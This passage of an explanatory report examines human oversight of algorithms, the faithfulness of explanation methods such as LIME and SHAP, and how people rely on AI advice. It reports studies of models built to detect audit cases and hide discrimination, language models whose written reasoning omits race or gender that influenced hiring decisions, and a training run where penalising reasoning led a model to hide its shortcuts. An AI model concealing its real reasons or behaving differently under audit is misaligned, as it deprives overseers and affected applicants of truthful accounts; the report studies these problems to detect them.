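In July 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother wanted him to move into her apartment, so the manager of her building had him screened by a program called CrimSAFE. It reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, offence or outcome. The manager refused him, although Arroyo had never been convicted of a crime.

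A human made the decision in Arroyo's case, but couldn't have reviewed the report properly without seeing the record behind it. A person's involvement can therefore mean little. Green (2021) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments around the world have made human oversight central to their rules for algorithms. Uber's dispute over the fine it received from the Dutch data protection authority in August 2026 is also largely about whether people took part in the company's decisions about drivers.

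A reviewer needs the whole file, including the original records and anything the applicant wants to add. They also need time. Someone who has to clear 120 cases in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, which is hardly enough to read a letter from a hospital, let alone call the applicant. And they need the authority to overrule the software without risking their job. If managers question every reversal but never question a reviewer who agrees with the software, agreeing is always the safest choice.

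Without these conditions, the reviewer mainly serves to take the blame. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who calls such people "moral crumple zones". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An organisation could check whether its reviewers do more than take the blame by mixing files with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. It could also ask applicants whether anyone responded to what they said, since a reviewer may catch every error without listening to them.

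Real review takes staff and time, which reduces the savings that led the organisation to automate. The organisation will therefore find it hard to promise such review for every decision.

### Which decisions to keep for people

Susienka would have humans make the decisions that affect people where they are most vulnerable, probably those about liberty, health and relationships, and wants the public to debate the exact list. Susienka might allow exceptions, such as when someone from a group that courts have long treated unfairly prefers an AI judge. Tasioulas also thinks the answer depends on the case, including the area of law, the values at stake and the available resources.

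Huq would also keep some decisions away from software, including those that require moral judgement and those that depend on qualities that cannot be measured, such as how good a teacher is. That would leave much of a trial to people. The disagreement is mainly about bail, parole and benefits, which Huq regards largely as matters of prediction or of applying fixed rules. Bail shows why both sides have a point. Software may predict better than a judge whether a defendant will return to court. How high the risk must be to justify jailing someone who has not been convicted is a moral question. A legislature could answer it for everyone by setting a threshold, but then no one would have to consider what jail would do to a particular defendant.

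Some authors would reserve decisions for people even when only money is at stake. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) asks whether English courts should enforce an AI system's decision when two construction companies have agreed to let it settle their dispute. Meliniotis argues that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgement, so better technology wouldn't answer the question. The argument from vulnerability is weak here, since both companies chose the system and neither faces prison or illness.

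Most loans also fall outside Susienka's list, and a lender doesn't have a judge's duties towards the people it assesses. The applicant who scored 4 has good reason to want a person who can correct the payment record and consider the hospital's letter, but it is harder to argue that the lender would wrong them by letting software make the first decision. The case for a human decision is stronger if the applicant would lose their home because of a refusal.

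## Whether explanations of opaque systems are true

Anyone who owes a refused applicant an explanation must give a true one. That is harder with the thousand trees than with the points formula, because methods such as LIME and SHAP may describe the trees wrongly.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if the factors it names really drove the output. Suppose the trees refused the applicant mainly because the application was made at two in the morning, but the lender cites the missed payment. The explanation is unfaithful, even though the applicant did miss a payment and most people would find that a sensible reason. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the time of day, which sounds absurd, so people can't judge faithfulness by whether an explanation sounds right. An explanation can also be partly faithful, if it names real factors but leaves out another that mattered.

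Researchers usually have no list of correct reasons to check an opaque model's explanations against, and they haven't always looked for another way to check them. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods, and a third of those papers evaluated their explanations anecdotally.

### Artificial applicants and conflicting answers

The altered cases that LIME and SHAP run through a model can be unlike any real person. For example, if an applicant is 60 and has 35 years of credit history, a method may test the effect of age by substituting another customer's age of 25 and leaving the credit history unchanged. The result is a 25-year-old with 35 years of credit history, which is impossible. The trees were trained on the lender's records, which contain no such person, so their output for this case is close to arbitrary. That output still affects the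 shares that the lender reports to the real applicant.

Restricting SHAP to past applicants who match on the known details avoids this, but SHAP can then give a share to an input the model ignores, because that input is correlated with one the model uses.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rule of Thumb* that both methods also assume the output usually changes when a few details change. A system that answers only yes or no will often give the same answer to almost all the altered cases, so the method gets little information from them.

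Attributions also depend on the choice of comparison. In the earlier loan example, income had a share of −2 under one comparison and none under another, so "your income lowered your score" is neither true nor false until the lender says whom it is comparing the applicant with. This is why Sarpong and Commey think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is right.

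Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared how similarly six methods ranked the inputs behind a prediction, across four tasks. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the median was below 0.5.

Explanation methods can disagree even about whether a factor counted for or against someone. Rawal and colleagues used several methods to explain a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. The patient's body mass index lowered the prediction according to SHAP but raised it according to LIME, and a third method ranked a measure of family history first. Someone explaining the prediction could pick whichever method gave a convenient answer, and the patient would have no way of noticing.

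### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that part of this problem is unavoidable for feature attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the person's score and the comparison score. It is linear if the shares it gives for the sum of two models equal the sums of the shares it gives for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's weights needn't add up to the output.

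If a model could be any member of a fairly rich class, such as neural networks, these shares can't guarantee a prediction better than a guess about how it would respond to a small change in the person's inputs. For example, two lenders score applicants on income alone. Both give this applicant a 4, and both give the average applicant, who earns €50,000, an 8.

| Income | Lender A's score | Lender B's score |
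|---|---|---|
| €40,000 (the applicant) | 4 | 4 |
| €41,000 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| €50,000 (the average) | 8 | 8 |

A complete method has to give income a share of 4 − 8 = −4 at both lenders. Yet an extra €1,000 would help the applicant at lender A and hurt them at lender B. Whatever the applicant concludes from the −4 about the effect of extra income will be right for one lender and wrong for the other, which is no better than guessing at random.

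More inputs don't solve the problem, because of linearity. Let f be any scoring model, and let h be a small wrinkle that depends only on income. It is zero at €40,000 and at €50,000, but falls steeply just above €40,000. SHAP gives this wrinkle no shares when it compares the applicant with the average one, so

$$\phi(f + h) = \phi(f) + \phi(h) = \phi(f)$$

The lender can change how its model treats incomes close to the applicant's without changing the share SHAP assigns to any feature, even though the right advice about a small rise in income may now be the opposite. This is possible because of completeness, which Lundberg and Lee counted among SHAP's strengths. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the difference between the average score and this applicant's score, so they need not show how a small change would affect the score, which is what the applicant wants to know.

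The theorem doesn't show that SHAP is usually wrong. Real models may seldom have such wrinkles, and some, such as the points formula, can't have them. An applicant who knows that the lender uses a weighted sum can infer from a share of −2 and a €10,000 shortfall that each €10,000 is worth 2 points. But this inference depends on knowing something about the model besides the shares.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether €1,000 more would help, the lender can score the application again at €41,000. This is simpler than computing shares and answers the applicant's question.

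### Models that hide discrimination

In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that an organisation could also deliberately build a model that discriminates but still gets innocent-looking explanations. Some explanation methods test a model on artificial cases that differ recognisably from real people, so the model can discriminate against real applicants and treat the artificial ones fairly. Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test.

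Slack and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on models built from two crime datasets and one credit dataset. For the original discriminating models, both methods correctly ranked race or sex as the most important input. For the disguised versions, they attributed the importance to inputs unrelated to race or sex, even though the decisions about real people stayed almost the same. In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated the experiment on the COMPAS data and got nearly identical results.

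They also measured how well a model must recognise artificial cases for the disguise to work, using a score that reaches 1 when recognition is perfect. LIME resisted the disguise until the score reached about 0.75, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to weaken at about 0.5, but more gradually. Chauhan and colleagues therefore tried multiplying the two methods' results for each input, and the combination resisted better than either method alone. But they tested it only on disguises designed to fool LIME or SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair test would need one designed to fool the combination.

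These experiments show that a regulator can't clear a lender just because LIME and SHAP find nothing wrong, although none of them shows that a real lender has disguised a model in this way.

### Detecting the disguise

A model that discriminates and a disguised version of it make nearly the same decisions, so testing their accuracy can't distinguish them. In January 2026, Rawal and colleagues examined whether people can tell a true explanation of such a model from a false one.

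Some existing checks are too crude to show whether an explanation is true to the model, because they compare only the order in which the explanation ranks the inputs with the order of the model's own weights. If one model gives two inputs weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3, any explanation gets the same score for both, even though the first model relies much more heavily on its main input.

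Other checks change the inputs identified as important in an explanation and measure how much the output changes, or change the supposedly unimportant inputs and test whether the output stays the same. These checks also need artificial cases, so the disguise can defeat them.

Rawal and colleagues proposed a check called AXE that uses only real cases. Suppose a lender secretly approves men and refuses women, and AXE is used to judge two explanations of one woman's refusal. If the explanation is her sex, AXE looks up other women who applied, finds that the lender refused them, and correctly predicts her refusal. If the explanation is her income, AXE looks up the five applicants with the closest incomes. Three are men whom the lender approved, so AXE wrongly predicts approval. An explanation method's score is the share of people whose outcomes AXE correctly predicts from the method's explanations.

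Across ten disguised models, AXE always scored the true explanation higher than the false one. On a disguised credit model, for instance, it gave 1.00 to explanations that named the protected characteristic and 0.68 to those that named the decoy. The check that changes important inputs failed on three of the ten models, and the one that changes unimportant inputs failed on seven.

The test was easier than a real audit because Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations themselves, each with a single important input, and every model discriminated by one characteristic. AXE measures which facts predict a decision, and these may not be the facts that caused it. If nearly everyone in a postcode has the same ethnicity, an explanation that names the postcode will score about as well as one that names ethnicity, whichever the model uses. An auditor also needs to know each applicant's sex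 or ethnicity, which a lender may never have recorded.

*Rule of Thumb*, published in August 2026, uses the same idea to produce explanations. The method learns from records of a system's decisions how much each fact about a person should change a guess about the outcome. It doesn't need to rerun the system, whereas by default SHAP reruns it 500 times per explanation and LIME 5,000 times. The disguise doesn't work against it either, because the method uses no artificial cases.

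The drawback is that the new method explains how learning a fact about someone should change a guess about the model's prediction. It doesn't explain how the model used that fact, which is what a refused applicant usually wants to know. For one 30-year-old whom a model gave a 23.5% risk of diabetes, SHAP indicated that the person's age had raised the prediction, while the new method indicated that age had lowered it. Both can be correct, because if most 30-year-olds get low predictions, learning that someone is 30 should lower the guess, whatever the model does with age.

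Part of the evidence for the new method is also weak. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues used it to explain a language model's predictions about court appeals, and checked whether it picked out the passages that human readers had marked as important. The method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62. But agreement with human readers shows only that an explanation is plausible, since the model may have reacted to other passages. Rawal and colleagues had made the same objection in January to tests that reward an explanation for highlighting the "correct" part of an image.

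In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that no after-the-fact method can certify that a model reasons fairly. They imagine two approved loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model rewards one more for income and penalises the other more for debt. Say the first gains 10 points for income and loses 1 for debt, scoring 9, while the second gains 8 and loses 2, scoring 6. The threshold is 5, so both get the loan, and comparing the outcomes does not reveal the unequal treatment. If their debts doubled, and the deductions with them, the first would score 8 and the second 4, so only the second would be refused.

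A true explanation would expose this difference before it harmed anyone. But Popoola and Sheppard argue that observed data can't show whether group membership changed the reasoning without further assumptions, because that is a causal question. Their argument is most convincing when an auditor sees only a system's inputs and outputs, since an auditor who can read the code can at least look for a part that treats artificial cases differently.

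### When a language model writes its own reasons

Instead of using LIME or SHAP, employers can ask a language model to assess a candidate and write down its reasoning. The text is easy to read and refers to the candidate's actual experience, but nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the decision.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several models real résumés from the information technology sector and asked whether to offer the candidate an interview. They changed only the names, to signal a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In this simple setting, the models treated the groups almost equally.

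Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic. They added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These changes produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. For one open model, Mistral Small, the gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description of its culture, a possible cause of the gaps, made little difference.

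Asking models for reasons changed their behaviour but did not make it reliable. When the prompt included Meta's description, three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when they also had to be highly selective.

Where bias remained, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for keywords and had another model, GPT-4o, review them, but found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason at length before answering. Its decisions on 63 résumés changed when the signalled race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

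Suppose the model rejects a candidate, with lack of cloud computing experience as the stated reason, but accepts the same résumé under another name. The candidate may indeed lack that experience, but this can't be the whole reason for the rejection, because the accepted candidate lacked it too. The rejected candidate, who sees only the first decision, would probably believe the explanation and take a course in cloud computing.

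Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful when a model needs the intermediate steps to reach its answer. Deciding whether a claimant's income exceeds a legal limit is such a task, since the model may have to add up several payslips, and anyone can check the sum. Judging a résumé is not, because a model can easily find a plausible reason for either decision.

The models in that study are now old, but a result from October 2026 suggests that developers can accidentally make the problem worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the discussed shortcuts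 would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The run didn't involve hiring, so it doesn't show what would happen to a screening system. Still, if a company penalized its model for mentioning a candidate's race, the model might stop mentioning race while still being influenced by it.

### What rough explanations and internal tests can show

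People can more easily use an imperfect explanation to find a fault in a model than to certify that the model has none. In the experiments with disguised models, LIME and SHAP identified race or sex as the main factor when nobody had hidden it. A lender whose model discriminates by accident hasn't built a disguise, and its own developers want to find the problem. A rough explanation can give them a useful warning, as it did with the religion classifier, and they can then test the suspicion by running the model on altered cases.

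Smaller influences are harder to catch this way. *Rule of Thumb* includes an experiment in which a language model selected candidates for an IT job. For two of the résumés, the method found race, gender and political preferences relatively unimportant compared with work experience. That finding could be accurate even if the model produced gaps like those in Karvonen and Marks's study. If experience settles most applications and race matters only in borderline ones, a list of the most important factors can leave out race even when it decided a borderline case.

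Inspecting a model's internals gave Karvonen and Marks better evidence than reading its reasons. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these over texts that signalled one race and over texts that signalled the other. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model seems to represent race. They did the same for gender. They then edited the activations, v, while the model was reading a résumé:

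$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activations lie along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 6 on this measure and the other 2, the edit sets every résumé's value to 4 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a college, such as Howard, a historically Black university, or Georgetown. This is evidence about what caused the gaps, because they shrank when Karvonen and Marks removed the model's representation of race without changing the résumé. The method also required no unrealistic candidates.

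The method has its own limits. The direction may carry other information that correlates with race, and Karvonen and Marks admit that a college also signals prestige and region. The edit lowered one model's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 percentage points, and the other three models' scores by about 1 point or less. The method requires access to the model's internals, so they could use it only on open models, and an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet couldn't use it. The results are averages over many résumés, so they show that race influenced the decisions as a whole, but not whether it determined the decision about any particular candidate.

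### Checking one explanation

For a single refusal, the most useful explanation makes a claim that someone can test. In the earlier table of tree scores, the applicant with one missed payment and one home move scored 4. If the lender writes that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment, it can test this by running the same version of the model on the application with the missed payment removed. The score is 8, so the claim is true. If the lender writes that the missed payment was the reason for the refusal, it overstates its role. Without the home move, the score would have been 6, which is also enough for approval, so a faithful letter would mention both the missed payment and the move.

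A share of the score is harder to test, because no single run of the model could prove it wrong. The lender can recompute the shares using several comparisons it is willing to defend. If missed payments rank first every time, the applicant can place some trust in that ranking. With the points formula, the ranking changed, so the lender would have to tell the applicant which comparison it used and why.

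Someone also has to look for factors that the explanation leaves out. If the system has 30 inputs, the lender can change each one separately in 30 runs (more if it tries several values) and each pair in another 435, but it can't try all of the more than one billion combinations. If the system is a language model, the same application may get different answers on different runs, so the lender has to repeat each test many times before it can attribute a change to an applicant's name or college.

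These tests are reliable only if the tester has access to the version of the model that made the decision, and if the altered applications look real enough that a disguised model would treat them like any other. If the lender is under suspicion, an outsider has to run the tests.

The lender could also estimate how reliable its explanations are by checking a random sample. If 1% of them were false, the chance of 300 all passing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean result would suggest that fewer than 1 in 100 are false, though the next applicant's explanation could still be one of them. The lender can check every counterfactual before sending the letter, because each check takes only one extra run of the model.

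## Whether explanations improve decisions and understanding

An explanation can be true without improving anyone's decisions or understanding. A loan officer may read it and make the same mistakes as before, and a refused applicant may not understand it. The officer mainly needs to know when the software is wrong, while the applicant needs to know what happened, whether it was a mistake and what to do next.

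### Relying on software too much or too little

People overrely on a system if they accept its output when it is wrong, and underrely on it if they ignore its output when it is right. To measure both, researchers often ask people to decide, show them the system's advice and let them decide again. If the advice matches the first decision, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. For the other cases, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four results:

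| | Keeps the first decision | Switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, software wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Person wrong, software right | Underreliance | Correct reliance on the software |

In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, the officer and the tool were both right about 62, only the tool was right about 24, and only the officer was right about 8. Let a be the share of the 24 in which the officer accepts the tool's good advice, and s the share of the 8 in which the officer resists its bad advice. Then

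$$\text{correct decisions} = 62 + 24a + 8s$$

The officer who deferred in a quarter of disagreements (a = 0.25 and s = 0.75) got 74 right. Suppose an explanation only makes the tool more persuasive, so that the officer defers in three quarters of disagreements. The total rises to 62 + 18 + 2 = 82, although the officer is no better at telling good advice from bad and accepts bad advice three times as often. With a tool less accurate than the officer, the same explanation would have lowered the total. If an experiment reports only accuracy, readers can therefore mistake persuasion for better judgement.

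### How people treat advice

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and paid them for correct answers. After answering, participants saw the output of a system that was right 86% of the time, and they could then change their answers. They scored 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for people without the system. According to *Accuracy is not all you need!*, when participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

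*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports that doctors and medical students improved at diagnosing ear infections when they had a fictitious AI of the same accuracy. But the students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely both to accept its wrong advice and to reject its correct advice. Telling them to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would have fixed one of these problems and worsened the other.

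Experts also rely too heavily on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

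People can make worse decisions with a more accurate tool. In 2022 Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate tool spent less time on the task and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

People also pass on a system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates to interview for 16 kinds of job. For each job, participants saw five résumés, four of them from equally qualified men, and picked three. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI recommended only one group, they favoured that group up to 90% of the time. Some people followed biased recommendations even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

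The experiment shows that a human reviewer may not remove a system's bias, though it doesn't show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate, because the main candidates were equally qualified. The finding matters because 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said in one survey that they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). An explanation might not have helped these reviewers, since the AI could truthfully have listed the good qualifications of everyone it recommended.

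Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary.

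One set of experiments in the review suggests why. The AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. If so, the officers who most need the lender's tool may also have the most trouble judging when to trust it.

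### What an explanation adds

In the 2024 review, experiments that showed people an explanation had no better results than those that didn't. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. Its two main results (g = 0.53 and −0.35) were similar to those of the 2024 review, but people gained more from the AI, compared with working alone, when it gave explanations.

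That is some evidence that explanations help, but it isn't strong. The experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways, such as the task, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so explanations could produce it by persuading people to follow a good model's advice more often, without improving their judgement.

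Experiments that vary only the explanation are more informative. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of support on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the American law school admission test. By design, the AI was right on exactly 60% of the items. Each group had 20 people.

| Task and support | Accepted right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
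|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles: answer and language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

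On the logic questions, the language model's explanations helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones, which persuasion alone couldn't do. People still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected. On the puzzles, the differences between kinds of support were small enough to be due to chance.

A likely reason for the contrast is that a reader can check each step of a written argument against the question, but a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. This fits two studies cited in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, in which explanations designed to make the system's answer easier to check reduced overreliance. A loan officer can check a claim about an applicant's income against a payslip, but can't tell from reading an explanation whether home moves predict default.

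Explanations have had mixed results among professionals. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and others got a diagnosis from GPT-4, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Getting the diagnosis with reasoning raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points over getting the diagnosis alone, and by 12.2 points over working alone.

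But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. The reasoning still showed a benefit in one analysis that adjusted for this, but no significant benefit in another that was restricted to cases where the model did equally well in every format. The reasoning doesn't seem to have helped radiologists reject bad advice, since they accepted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with it and 25% to 31% of the time without it.

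*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations did little to help ten clinicians estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw a model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw which training images the model had compared with the scan. The second improvement could easily be due to chance, and the model alone was off by only 9.4 days. Some clinicians did worse with explanations. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but neither age nor experience predicted which clinicians those would be.

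Reviews disagree about whether explanations improve clinicians' performance. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies, of which five reported gains, six no effect and two harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better performance in 23 of 34 studies. But many of those studies compared clinicians before and after they got AI support, so some of the gain may come from the advice rather than the explanation. Jackson and colleagues' count is the better guide to what explanations add, though it covers few studies.

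### More confidence without better judgement

In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61), but the explanation raised it to 3.81 without making their answers more accurate.

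The clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study also became slightly more confident when they were given explanations, although they didn't trust the model more. In the review of medical imaging, trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments. If a lender asks its officers whether they like the explanations, they could answer enthusiastically, but the lender would learn nothing about their decisions from that.

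Explanations may still keep people alert. In a 2024 study by Spatola, described in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, a chatbot helped people solve reasoning puzzles and later made more mistakes. People who had seen only its answers relied on it as much as before, while those who had also seen explanations had relied on it less from the start.

### Other ways to present advice

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into two groups. Some help people understand the system by providing explanations or stating how certain it is. Others make people weigh the evidence themselves, for example by asking them to commit to an answer before they see the advice, or by giving them evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation.

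Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can make people reject good advice. Schemmer's participants committed first and then mostly ignored a very accurate system. In Cohen and colleagues' three-stage experiment, each extra point of confidence in the first answer cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders directly, and clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. In the loan example, the tool corrects the officer in 24 cases and could mislead them in 8. To improve accuracy overall, committing first would therefore have to raise resistance to bad advice by more than three percentage points for every point by which it lowered acceptance of good advice.

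Showing several options can also increase reliance on wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues gave some radiologists a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on an answer too early. But when the first diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists accepted it 63% to 80% of the time, more than twice as often as those who got a single diagnosis. Their overall accuracy was only 2.5 points higher than that of radiologists without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The list ranked diagnoses by likelihood, so a format that gives the evidence against each one might still help.

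Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the AI's answer had been used whenever the AI was clearly more confident in it than in any other, and the person's answer had been used otherwise. They calculated this afterwards from one group's answers, so the approach still needs a proper test. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review also found larger gains where people and AI handled different parts of a task.

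Warnings and training have had uneven effects. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, some people first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, here between race and status. They were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. But when business consultants used GPT-4 on a problem it handled badly, those with brief training in how to use it did 29% worse than consultants working without AI, while those without training did 16% worse.

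Explanations can also warn people about bias directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that 48 online participants made fairer parole decisions when they saw information about the bias in an AI's predictions. The researchers generated that information at random, so the experiment tested how people respond to such warnings, not whether a real method could produce accurate ones.

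### What refused applicants understand

American lenders have long given reasons for refusing credit. Since 2011 they have also had to send many applicants their credit score, with codes and short descriptions of what lowered it. In a survey of 200 lenders by the credit-scoring company VantageScore, more than 75% worried that consumers didn't understand these notices, and only 10% said their customers understood the codes well (CNN Money, 2014). The survey is over a decade old and collected lenders' opinions without testing applicants' understanding, but lenders had little reason to exaggerate problems with notices they send themselves.

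Better wording might make explanations easier to understand. When the Federal Reserve tested other financial disclosures on consumers, it found that small changes in wording could significantly improve understanding, though some content remained difficult even in plain language.

*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) studied how lay people judge explanations of decisions about someone's own life. In one scenario, a bank refuses a 67-year-old a loan to renovate her home, and she asks its chatbot why. People rated explanations that contrast the result with an alternative, or that give only a few main reasons. These ratings measure which explanations people like, but not whether the explanations improve their decisions. People can feel surer without being right more often, as the puzzle experiment showed.

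A stricter test of understanding is to ask people what the system would do in a new case. In several studies cited in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, people who had seen feature attributions or counterfactuals predicted the outputs no better than people who hadn't. This is a problem for recourse, because applicants may plan badly if they can't predict the effect of a change, such as moving house for a better-paid job.

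Measuring whether explanations help people spot errors requires another kind of test. Researchers could give volunteers a loan file with a short life history and insert a false missed payment into half of the files. They would then count how many people in each half objected to the payment record. If the letter explaining the decision made everyone suspicious, volunteers would catch the errors but also make many baseless complaints. If it mentioned only the applicant's home move, they would probably catch few errors.

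Tests of whether explanations help people judge fairness also need to compare ratings of sound and discriminatory decisions. If an explanation makes both a sound refusal and a discriminatory one seem fairer, it has reassured people without helping them tell the two apart. A useful explanation would widen the gap between the two ratings.

### What a field trial would have to measure

Most of these experiments are short and artificial. Of the 45 clinical studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinics and only one followed people over time, while 12 used simulated AI. Online participants usually know little about the task and have no stake in the result beyond a small payment, so they may get less from an explanation than a loan officer would. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review, crowdworkers did gain less from AI than other people.

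Explanations may also look more useful in laboratory studies than they are in practice. The AI in Cohen and colleagues' study was wrong 40% of the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The tool in the loan example is wrong about only 14 of 100 applications, so an officer would see longer runs of good advice and might stop reading the explanations.

To test whether explanations improve decisions, a lender could randomly assign loan officers to work without the tool, with its score alone, or with the score and an explanation. It should randomize officers rather than applications, because an officer who has read many explanations may remember them when judging files without one. The lender should run the trial for months and record what the tool would have decided alone. Jackson and colleagues also recommend measuring people's trust, what they do with the advice and how well they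 perform, since few studies have measured all three.

To tell overreliance from underreliance, the lender needs to know what the officer would have decided without the advice. It could ask officers for their judgement before they see the advice, but only on a small random sample of files, so that asking doesn't change how they handle the rest. To count mistaken refusals, it would also have to lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse.

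A trial with refused applicants would randomly vary the letter they receive. The lender could test their understanding soon afterwards, then count the errors they report, the reviews they request and win, and the loans they get later. The last of these needs many people. Suppose 20% of applicants who receive the usual notice get a loan within a year, and a better letter would raise that to 23%. To have about an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the trial would need

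$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.215 \times 0.785}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}000$$

applicants for each letter, where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. The lender should then follow the new borrowers until it knows whether they repay. If the better letter brings more approvals but also more defaults, applicants may have learned how to satisfy the model without becoming any more able to repay.

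## How to find out which values a system serves

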